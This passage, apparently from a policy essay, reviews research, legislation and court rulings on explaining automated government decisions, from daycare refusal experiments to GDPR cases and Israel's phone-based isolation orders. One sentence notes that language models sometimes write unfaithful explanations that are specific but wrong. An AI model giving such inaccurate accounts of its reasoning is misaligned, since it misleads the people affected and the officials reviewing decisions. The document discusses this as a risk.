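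Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons given. Some participants read only the decision, and the rest also read one of four kinds of reason. The table shows the reasons used in the daycare case and how much each kind raised fairness ratings across all three cases, compared with giving no reason. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| What the mother read, besides the refusal | Rise if an official decided | Rise if a machine decided |
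|---|---|---|
| The office follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Places depend on how much room the chosen centres have | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The same rule, and that she could have got a place further from home | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The same rule, and that the centres she chose are full | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated decisions higher when the letter gave any reason, and highest when the reason was about the person's own case. The largest rise, 1.22 points, is a fifth of the scale. Individual reasons also raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. With the other versions of the letter, people rated automated decisions about half a point lower than human decisions. This gap shrank to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause of the decision and 0.21 points when it gave a counterfactual. The remaining gap was still statistically significant in the daycare case, but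 no longer in the refugee and university cases.

Explaining individual decisions may increase acceptance more when a machine decides than when a person does, because people expect more from machines. *The Human Black-Box* describes three experiments about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, in which people demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a judge, by 0.36 to 0.73 standard deviations. So many people do seem to have the double standard that some philosophers complain about. But they also wanted transparency from judges, with an average demand between 4.7 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

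Henning and Langenbach's letters gave unusually simple reasons. If the centres are full, no child gets a place. The researchers acknowledge that people might react differently to decisions that involve discretion or rest on correlations, and a ministry with an inscrutable model may be unable to give such a simple reason. Participants also couldn't check whether the centres were full, so the experiment shows how people respond to a reason that sounds good, and a false one would presumably have received the same rating.

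### Whether people got what they wanted

In most other experiments, explanations also helped, though often only slightly. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested reactions to a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining an automated decision can make it seem more trustworthy. Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and confirmed this, but they also found that it matters whether the algorithm is accessible, which Grimmelikhuijsen had not found. FORRT's atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

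Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, including some for health and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation made people slightly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but privacy concerns persisted. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust. People's existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted trust better. In another experiment, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again.

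*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from explanations. In the study, 929 participants in Germany went through four simulated allocations of work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences and got what they wanted in a randomly chosen half of the cases. One group received no explanation, another a short list of the factors the AI considered, and another a technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

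Esch and colleagues found that a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people found the AI fair, trustworthy and acceptable. Explanations made no difference on average. On every measure, the data were at least roughly 300 times more likely under a model without an effect of explanation than under one with it. The researchers had expected explanations to matter more to people who received an unfavourable outcome, but they found strong evidence against this too.

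These results are hard to reconcile completely with Henning and Langenbach's. One difference is that Esch and colleagues explained how the system worked, not why a particular person had lost. In the daycare letters, individual reasons had the largest effects, but stating the general rule also raised ratings. Both experiments used hypothetical decisions, and someone who really loses a daycare place may care more about the loss, or the reason for it, than someone who imagines it.

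People tend to say they care less about the outcome of a decision than about how it was made. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants voted on proposals, gave interviews or did both. Their willingness to abide by a result depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. Some wanted to know who had voted and how, and one asked for "a sentence or two" about why a proposal had failed. But another admitted being happy with the process when a proposal passed and questioning its legitimacy when one failed.

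### Reasons in form only

Officials always have to follow the applicable regulations, so the sentence about them told the mother nothing about her case. It still increased acceptance of an official's decision nearly half as much as the full explanation did, and acceptance of an automated decision about a quarter as much. In the university case, when a human had decided, the sentence about regulations worked better than stating the rule and about as well as giving individual reasons. The rule was considerably longer than in the mother's case, which may have put people off.

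Researchers call empty explanations placebic, after the placebo pill. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several earlier tests. In one, empty explanations changed people's trust as much as real ones did. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, they raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. Lee and colleagues similarly found that empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest that such explanations can help machines too, though less than they help people.

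Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments on recommendations that the police give to the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested telling people specifically how to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form increased trust, and suggested that people may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

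So officials can make decisions seem somewhat more legitimate by explaining them. The sentence about regulations gives people some assurance that the office didn't act arbitrarily, but Robodebt's managers could have put the same sentence in their letters, and it would have been false. A specific but false reason might be even more persuasive, since individual reasons raised ratings most. Language models sometimes write unfaithful explanations, and these are more dangerous because they can be both specific and wrong.

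A better way to tell a real explanation from an empty one is to measure what people can do with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a chess experiment in which people did significantly better on test puzzles after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. Researchers could test public decisions similarly, by planting mistakes in some of the letters and counting how many people find them. The sentence about regulations presumably wouldn't help anyone find a mistake, even if it made the decision seem fair.

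### Canada's visa applicants

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines people subject to real decisions. It compares what Canada's immigration department disclosed about an algorithm that sorts temporary visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The department had completed a standard impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which required a long written answer. According to the assessment, the algorithm sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find some applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse anyone. The officers don't see the algorithm's rules or its analysis. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate, but its effect on rights and freedoms as little to none.

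The National Research Council reviewed the system and praised its transparency. The model is a decision tree, a series of branching questions that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree partly because it is easier to explain. But the assessment gives little detail about which facts the tree uses, and many supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

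Applicants tried to work out the criteria. One Reddit user wrote about a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover, reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and received a refusal letter citing insufficient assets. The user asked whether 1,500 dollars was "not enough". An Afghan living in Kuwait wanted to know how much money to show in the bank and whether to apply alone or with his family. Others compared waiting times after the official estimate rose from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wondered whether to apply again for her parents, whose support she needed before the birth.

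The readable decision tree did not help the traveller. An officer had refused him, and the letter gave a ground without saying how much money would have been enough. As with Robodebt, the missing information did not have to come from a complicated model. Das and colleagues trace the problem to disclosures that help institutions audit a system but don't help applicants understand their own results.

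Applicants who wrote about refusals often asked strangers what evidence would satisfy the department next time, without disputing that the refusal was legitimate. Das and colleagues point out that the advice they get is most useful to people with typical cases. They add that guessing at the criteria may tempt some applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which leads to more checks and longer delays for everyone.

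Only about 5 per cent of the roughly 3,200 posts concerned these visas, and people who post on Reddit aren't a representative sample of applicants. The posts also can't establish whether the algorithm affected any particular case, but they do show that people can go along with a decision while having little idea what it was based on.

### What users wanted from a contact-tracing app

*Effects of User Experience in Automated Information Processing on Perceived Usefulness* (Schrills, Kojan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 317 users of the Corona-Warn-App, which warned people in Germany about contacts with infected people. Users who felt they understood how the app processed information tended to find it more useful, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation between finding the app useful and thinking its results were informative was stronger, at 0.56.

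This was a survey of volunteers from social media, not an experiment, so it can't establish that explaining the app made it seem more useful. People who already liked the app may have felt that they understood it.

Schrills and colleagues asked users an open question about what information they wanted from the app, and counted 211 requests. Of these, 111 were about time, such as when the contact had happened or how long it had lasted, and 45 were about the place. Only 12 were about how the app calculated risk. Users also wanted to give the app information it lacked, such as whether they had worn a mask. The woman with the isolation order likewise wants to know about the contact and to supply missing facts.

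### Acceptance and the right to rule

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to power, that its holders use it rightfully. By this definition, the experiments come close to measuring legitimacy itself, and a ministry becomes more legitimate if its letters convince more people that it uses its power rightfully.

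Abiri has good reason to study such beliefs, because a safe and accurate system can still fail if people refuse to cooperate with it. Social media companies, for example, gave far more people a way to speak in public, but many people came to question why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri therefore recommends making rules for AI in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar forms, and giving people a credible way to have decisions reconsidered.

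But people can also see an authority as legitimate for the wrong reasons. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where the mere form of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as respect and a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Still, a censor can apparently gain acceptance by following published rules, even when the people it silences have no independent court to turn to. This helps predict whether people will obey the censor, but it does not show that the censor has any right to silence them.

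Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing", for instance when an organisation holds consultations that give nobody a real say. He warns that such displays backfire when people see through them. A display that nobody sees through is more worrying, and a theory based only on belief gives no grounds for criticising it. Abiri seems to rely on a further standard when he asks for impartial reviewers who can see the record, and for remedies that correct mistakes. Whether an institution has these doesn't depend on what people believe, so a convincing imitation wouldn't be enough. Pamuk applies this sort of standard directly by judging explanations on whether they help citizens scrutinise power.

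*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,201 people in the UK read about government uses of AI in tax, welfare and policing. Emphasising efficiency increased their trust in government but also made them feel they had less control over its decisions, so a government that measured only trust would have counted this as a success.

Acceptance would be better evidence of legitimacy if people could discover mistakes and still accepted the system. Complaints aren't reliable evidence either, because people tend to think a system unfair when it decides against them, whether or not it is. But the ministry can check a specific claim such as "my sister had my phone on Tuesday". If it began telling everyone the time of their contact, more people might notice mistakes and complain. The programme could then become less popular even as it became easier to correct.

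## What courts and legislation require public bodies to explain

A ministry that tells people when their contact happened may get more complaints, so it has a motive to withhold that information unless the law requires an explanation. In the European Union, the duty to explain automated decisions comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018. The United States has no such general statute, so people who challenge an opaque government system there often rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

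### Explanation in the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes certain automated decisions, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 defines these decisions and gives people a right not to be subject to them. They are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

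Neither article mentions a right to have a decision explained. That right appears only in Recital 71, a passage in the preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation, but they don't create duties by themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. An organisation can explain how its system works before the system makes any decisions, but it can explain a particular decision only afterwards. They thought Article 15 required only the general explanation. Legislators had considered a binding right to have decisions explained but left it in the preamble, which suggested they didn't want to make it compulsory.

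Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations differ so much. Someone who knows how a system works and what data it had about her can often work out why it made its decision. She can do this when the system applies a simple rule, but not when its model is inscrutable.

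### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her creditworthiness insufficient. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the decision to refuse her.

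Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her more. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, decided that the agency had already complied, although the agency had disclosed nothing new. CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

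The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't just send her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of the process as a reason to refuse.

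The CJEU's position is closer to Selbst and Powles's view than to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's. The court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, and it used Recital 71 to interpret the binding text. But the duty may be fairly easy to meet, because the court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had themselves recommended this kind of counterfactual explanation as a way to help people without revealing how the algorithm works internally.

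Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance for every case. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret, or another person's data, must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

CK may therefore have to trust someone else to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to have the formula, the value the agency gave to each fact about her, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify the agency's explanation. The CJEU didn't give her a right to all of this. Its solution resembles Lazar's proposal that officials explain secret systems to trusted representatives, but the authority or court examines one person's case and can order disclosure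 to that person.

### Consequences for public bodies

Article 15 also applies to public bodies, and nothing in the CJEU's answer limits it to companies. But part of the court's reasoning fits public bodies less well. The court said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their right under Article 22 to contest a decision. Article 22 guarantees that right only when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, and public bodies usually rely on a law. When they do, the right to contest the decision has to come from that law, from general administrative law or from the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

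This probably makes little difference to the duty to explain, since the same court held in *Heylens* in 1987 that the right to an effective remedy also requires that people know the reasons for a decision. A bigger limitation is that governments can restrict the right of access by law for purposes such as protecting other people's rights, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. A statute that let a ministry withhold a patient's name could easily meet this test, but one that let it withhold everything about every isolation order would be much harder to defend.

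Public bodies also can't avoid the duty just by having an official sign the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. So a contractor's fraud score may fall under Article 22 if a welfare office nearly always follows it, even though an official writes the letter.

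The trade secrets ruling matters to public bodies because they buy much of their software. A ministry can't refuse to explain a decision just because the model is confidential under its contract with a supplier. It has to obtain the information and, if there is a real conflict with the supplier's trade secrets, let the data protection authority or a court examine it.

The woman with the isolation order might find the right to see her own data more useful than the right to an explanation. A record that her phone was beside a patient's phone at three o'clock on Tuesday is data about her. It is also data about the patient, but after *Dun & Bradstreet* that alone doesn't justify refusing her everything.

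These rights work slowly, however. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request, so a ministry could lawfully explain a 14-day isolation order after it had ended. After CK won in the Austrian court, she waited more than five years for the CJEU to rule on what she was entitled to. The GDPR also doesn't cover police work against crime, which has its own directive, or national security. If a government had its security service track phones, as Israel did, people might have no rights under the GDPR.

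### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from one of the high-risk AI systems listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

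The list covers many public uses of AI, including systems for granting or reclaiming benefits, admitting students, policing, and deciding on asylum. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, but the right doesn't apply to these. EU law, or national law consistent with it, can make further exceptions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone subject to a fully automated decision may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

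In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that the European Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. The Act is mostly about product safety, and they consider Article 86 the only right in the strict sense that the Act gives affected people. Legislators made it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would cover decisions in which an official takes part. The SCHUFA ruling has since removed much of the difference. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 is still somewhat broader, and that in principle it covers any use of a system that is likely to have a material influence on the result.

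A listed system doesn't count as high-risk if it only does minor work that doesn't materially influence decisions. An organisation might try to escape the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for such work. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that this shouldn't succeed, because the organisation could then decide for itself whether people have a right to an explanation.

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's income averaging. Reclaiming benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act generally doesn't count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing however simple it is. Isolation orders don't obviously belong to any category on the Act's list, even when a learned model produces them.

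It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems on this list until 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article, read by itself, has applied since August.

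But the postponed rules include the one that classifies listed systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply in December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring such systems into line. If the exemption covers Article 86, a welfare office could refuse for more than three years to explain the system it is using in December 2026.

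The exemption is worded broadly enough to cover the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. Its preamble suggests that it is meant to spare manufacturers from redesigning and recertifying their products. Explaining a decision requires neither, so one could reasonably argue that the exemption should not extend to explanations. Enforcement is uncertain too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in the summer of 2026 several member states had still not appointed the authorities meant to supervise certain AI systems. For now, people who want an explanation from a public body have a safer claim under the GDPR or national law.

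French law is more specific. Since a reform in 2016, public bodies that use an algorithm to make a decision about someone must generally tell her so. If she asks, they must explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, and how it weighed the facts of her case. A fully automated decision is void if the notice doesn't mention the algorithm, but this sanction doesn't apply if the public body discloses the algorithm and explains it badly.

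### Judgments against opaque systems

In June 2022 the CJEU ruled on an EU directive that makes airlines give governments data about their passengers, such as their itineraries and how they paid. The authorities compare this data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

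One of the CJEU's reasons was that the directive requires authorities to use "pre-determined" criteria, and a self-learning system that can change its criteria or their weights without human review doesn't meet this requirement. The court also relied on the right to an effective remedy. Because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program had flagged a particular passenger, who would then struggle to prove discrimination. Officials also had to check every match by hand, and in 2018 and 2019 these checks had shown that at least five out of six people identified by the automated search were false positives. Officials can't do this check properly if they don't know why the program flagged a passenger.

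If engineers train a model once and then leave it unchanged, its criteria are fixed in advance even if nobody can read them, so the argument from legality doesn't apply. The argument from effective remedies still does, because a passenger has the same difficulty whether or not the model is still learning. The CJEU held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but it didn't require the authorities to publish their criteria. In court, he and the judge must normally be able to examine the criteria and programs, although the state can withhold them from him for reasons of national security.

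In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed the constitutionality of a bill that allowed more administrative decisions to be fully automated. Senators had objected, among other things, that officials would hand over their power to make rules to algorithms that define their own rules. The Council replied that the bill only let an algorithm apply rules and criteria that officials had set in advance, so officials weren't giving up any of their power.

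The Council upheld the bill, but held that its safeguards impose two strict limits on officials. If they can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, they can't use it as the only basis for a decision about a person. They must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to that person, in detail and intelligibly, how it dealt with her case. They therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without an official's control and approval.

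The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data, including records of people's work, debts and benefits, from different public bodies and report anyone who seemed worth investigating. The government refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to them. It didn't automatically tell people that the system had reported them.

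In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but the state had to strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy. The legislation was too opaque for anyone to check whether the state had done so. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination, and the court couldn't tell whether the government had dealt with this risk. The court also couldn't verify the government's claim that the model was fairly simple. It didn't find that SyRI was inaccurate or biased, but ruled against the state because outsiders had no way to check.

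The Houston teachers' case was about due process. The city's school district used scores from a private company's software to judge how much teachers had improved their students' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The method was a trade secret. The teachers' expert got limited access during the lawsuit but couldn't reproduce the scores, and the district didn't check them itself. Mistakes were also hard to correct because the software calculated the scores together, so changing one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

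In May 2017 a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed that a school district had denied teachers a fair procedure by basing dismissals on a company's scores, which the teachers had no meaningful way to check. He thought the company was entitled to keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. He rejected other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational use. The parties settled that autumn, before a final judgment, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores as long as they couldn't be verified.

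### The Loomis case

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a different result in another due process case in July 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included a high risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose owner keeps its workings secret. The judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him.

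The court held that he had enough information. The score came from his own answers and from public records, and he could check both. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the score. The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, but not to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include the score must also warn judges about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy of its method and evidence that it might rate too many members of minorities as high-risk.

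Loomis could check the inputs but not the calculation, so he could have spotted a clerk's mistake about his previous convictions but not a mistake in how the company weighed them. The Houston teachers couldn't check either well enough to reproduce their scores, and the scores could be the main reason for dismissing them. So the two rulings aren't flatly inconsistent, although prison is much more serious than losing a job.

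The weak point in *Loomis* is the assumption that judges can limit how much a score influences them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that computer recommendations may seem rational or infallible, and that people may follow them to reduce their own responsibility. A judge who is warned that a score may be biased can't tell from the warning how much to discount it. A judge who says that a score made no difference may also be sincere but mistaken.

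### A means of review or a condition of authority

These courts objected to opacity on different grounds, and might have accepted different remedies for it:

| Case | Main ground | What could have met the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger data, 2022 | Legality and effective remedy | Criteria that people set in advance, and matches that they can explain |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Legality and safeguards for the person affected | Officials who approve every change to the rules and can explain each result |
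| SyRI, 2020 | Privacy | Enough disclosure for someone independent to check the system |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | Due process | A way for teachers to verify their scores |
| Loomis, 2016 | Due process, but the claim failed | The court was satisfied with access to the inputs and a warning to judges |

None of these courts held that a government that can't explain its decisions loses its right to make them. In the passenger data and Houston cases, explanation or verification mattered mainly because people needed it to correct mistakes or go to court. On this view, a different safeguard that served those purposes equally well might be enough.

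The French decision comes closest to treating explanation as a condition of authority. Officials who can't explain an algorithm have no power to let it decide alone, even if it decides correctly and the person can appeal. They can still make the same decision themselves, so a tax office that buys an inscrutable model keeps its authority over taxes. Explanation is therefore a condition of using that authority legitimately when an algorithm decides alone.

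The SyRI judgment is closer to Lazar's publicity requirement, because the state lost without anyone showing that it had misused its power. But the court's reasoning was narrower. European human rights law requires a state to justify any interference with private life, and a state that keeps the relevant facts secret may fail to do so. Lazar's requirement applies to every use of power over people, whether or not it involves their private data.

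Courts may also tend to see explanations as a means of review because reviewing decisions is their job. They apply existing law, and a judge doesn't need a theory of authority to strike down a system because a statute didn't authorise it, as Israel's Supreme Court did with phone tracking. So these judgments can't settle whether Lazar is right. They do show that courts can enforce a duty to explain, and that they can do so against a whole system, not just by sending one decision back for better reasons.

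### Rights to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people who want to challenge a decision need evidence more than explanations. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still can't tell whether the organisation calculated it correctly. To find out, she would have to check the data, compare her treatment with that of similar people, or test what happens when the data changes.

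Stewart examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. In the 120 that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), compared with one of 11 for people who got none. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, about as many succeeded after no explanation as after a detailed one, and all four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

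Stewart doesn't claim that access to evidence caused these successes. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, and organisations may settle when the evidence looks bad for them. Stewart also classified the cases alone, and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do this already have a stronger case, so the measure is partly circular. Very few cases lacked evidence, and the paper's tables give different counts of how many of those failed.

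Stewart's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on these figures, is to give people a right to test the system themselves. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could enter altered versions of her own data into a test copy of the model that decided her case, up to 50 times, and see how the result changes. In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She still doesn't know how the model works, but she has good evidence that it treats older applicants worse, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

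This differs from a counterfactual explanation because Maria chooses what to change. An employer would be unlikely to tell her that she would have got the job if she were 20 years younger. The right would therefore reduce the power organisations have in deciding what to disclose, a power that also worries Pamuk, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan. The organisation could still cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and that organisations keep records for three years.

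Testing can't fully replace explanation. With 50 attempts, Maria can't search through hundreds of facts, so she needs some idea of where to look. Stewart suggests that standard tests for traits such as age and sex would use only 10 to 15 attempts, but these wouldn't help someone whose score is low for an unusual reason. A short explanation of which facts mattered most would make the remaining attempts far more useful. Stewart also accepts that evidence is of little use if there is nowhere to appeal, the reviewer has no clear standards or nobody corrects the mistake.

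There is a good case for public bodies to combine the two. If a welfare office used a learned model to detect fraud, claimants could test whether their nationality affected their scores, which even the judges couldn't find out under the Dutch system. The office might want a lawyer or another representative to run the tests so that people couldn't learn to evade detection.

The woman with the isolation order would gain less from testing. She could learn that a ten-minute contact wouldn't have triggered the order, but the model would still attribute her sister's contact to her.

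## Automated alerts that order people to isolate or restrict their movement

In 2020 and early 2021, Israel ordered hundreds of thousands of people into isolation because its security service had matched their phones with patients' phones. China gave people a coloured code that determined whether they could go out. These measures are hard cases for anyone who thinks officials owe people an explanation, because an infected person can pass on a disease while the ministry prepares one. But an order that takes effect immediately and is hard to check is also useful to officials who want to confine someone for other reasons.

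### From phone records to an order

Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, used a classified database, "the Tool", which it had developed to fight terrorism. Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* explains that the Tool collects data on everyone who uses a phone in Israel, including where they are, whom they call and text, and which websites they visit, but not what they say or write. The Tool had existed for 18 years before it became public during the pandemic. No independent body monitored its use, and the rules for storing and deleting the data were secret.

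The government had practical reasons for using it. Patients forget where they have been and can't name the strangers who sat near them on a bus. A voluntary app would have missed half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis who didn't own smartphones.

Under the procedure that the Israeli Ministry of Health published in August 2020, the ministry sent the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number and phone number. The Shin Bet looked for people who had been close to the patient and sent back their details, with the date, hour and place of the last contact where possible. The ministry then texted them that they had been near a patient at a certain time and had to isolate. If someone didn't register as being in isolation, the ministry could give her name to the police, but it had to wait at least 24 hours so that she could object.

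The ministry needed consent from patients who were journalists, ministers, deputy ministers or members of parliament before it could have the Shin Bet trace their contacts. Journalists have sources to protect, but it is less obvious why politicians, who had approved tracing without consent for everyone else, needed the same exemption.

The message said that "an epidemiological investigation" had found the contact, which suggests that an investigator had looked into it. But phone tracking alone had identified 70,051 of the 70,949 people who received messages in the first week after the tracking resumed in July 2020, according to *Eroding Trust* (Toch, 2020). *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, an official audit by the State Comptroller of Israel, later recommended that the ministry consider rewording the message to describe the location findings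 more precisely.

### What people could find out

The Forward interviewed a Pilates instructor named Sapir, who got a message one Saturday about a contact between four and five o'clock the previous Saturday. She remembered being on the beach with two friends, neither of whom got an order, and then cycling home. She spent four hours trying and failing to reach the ministry by phone, and couldn't understand how the ministry knew when the contact had happened but not where. She later got a second order, for a time when she said she had been at home alone.

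Shir Mizrahi, a teacher, was luckier, because she knew who the patient was. She had swapped parking spaces with a colleague who later tested positive. They had been near each other for three minutes, at a distance, and hadn't spoken. The ministry's threshold for isolation was roughly 15 minutes within two metres, so she knew what was wrong with her order.

Toch writes that when the tracking resumed in July, people at first had no way to appeal. The ministry set up an appeal process a few days later, but calls overwhelmed its hotline. In its August procedure, the ministry promised an answer within 24 hours. Officials would consider the person's own account of where she had been, and could ask the Shin Bet to check again. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) notes that people had to stay in isolation until they got a decision.

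The Jerusalem Post advised readers to appeal if they were sure "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that they hadn't been exposed, and warned them that lying to get out of isolation was illegal. People who know only the hour of their supposed exposure can rarely be that sure, and Sapir could hardly know that nobody near her on the beach was infected.

### How many orders were wrong

Estimates of the error rate differ widely. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* (O'Connell, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent after the first month of tracking, but doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. The figure comes from a 2020 article by Amit and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Verfassungsblog, discussing the Supreme Court's ruling of March 2021, reports that about 40 per cent of messages were unjustified "upon examination", without giving the number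 of messages officials examined.

Both figures could be right if officials mainly examined the orders that people appealed against. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ministry sends 100,000 orders, 12,500 people appeal, and the ministry cancels 40 per cent of the orders under appeal. It has then cancelled 5,000 orders, or 5 per cent of the total.

In this illustration, nobody has examined the other 87,500 orders. If one in ten of them was wrong, there would be another 8,750 mistakes, and the true error rate would be 13.75 per cent. Some people may fail to appeal because they can't get through, or because they don't know enough to tell that the order is wrong, so a ministry that tells people less could appear to make fewer mistakes.

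The number of cancelled orders is also an imperfect count of mistakes, because an official who has to decide within a day, largely on the person's own account, may release some people who really were near a patient.

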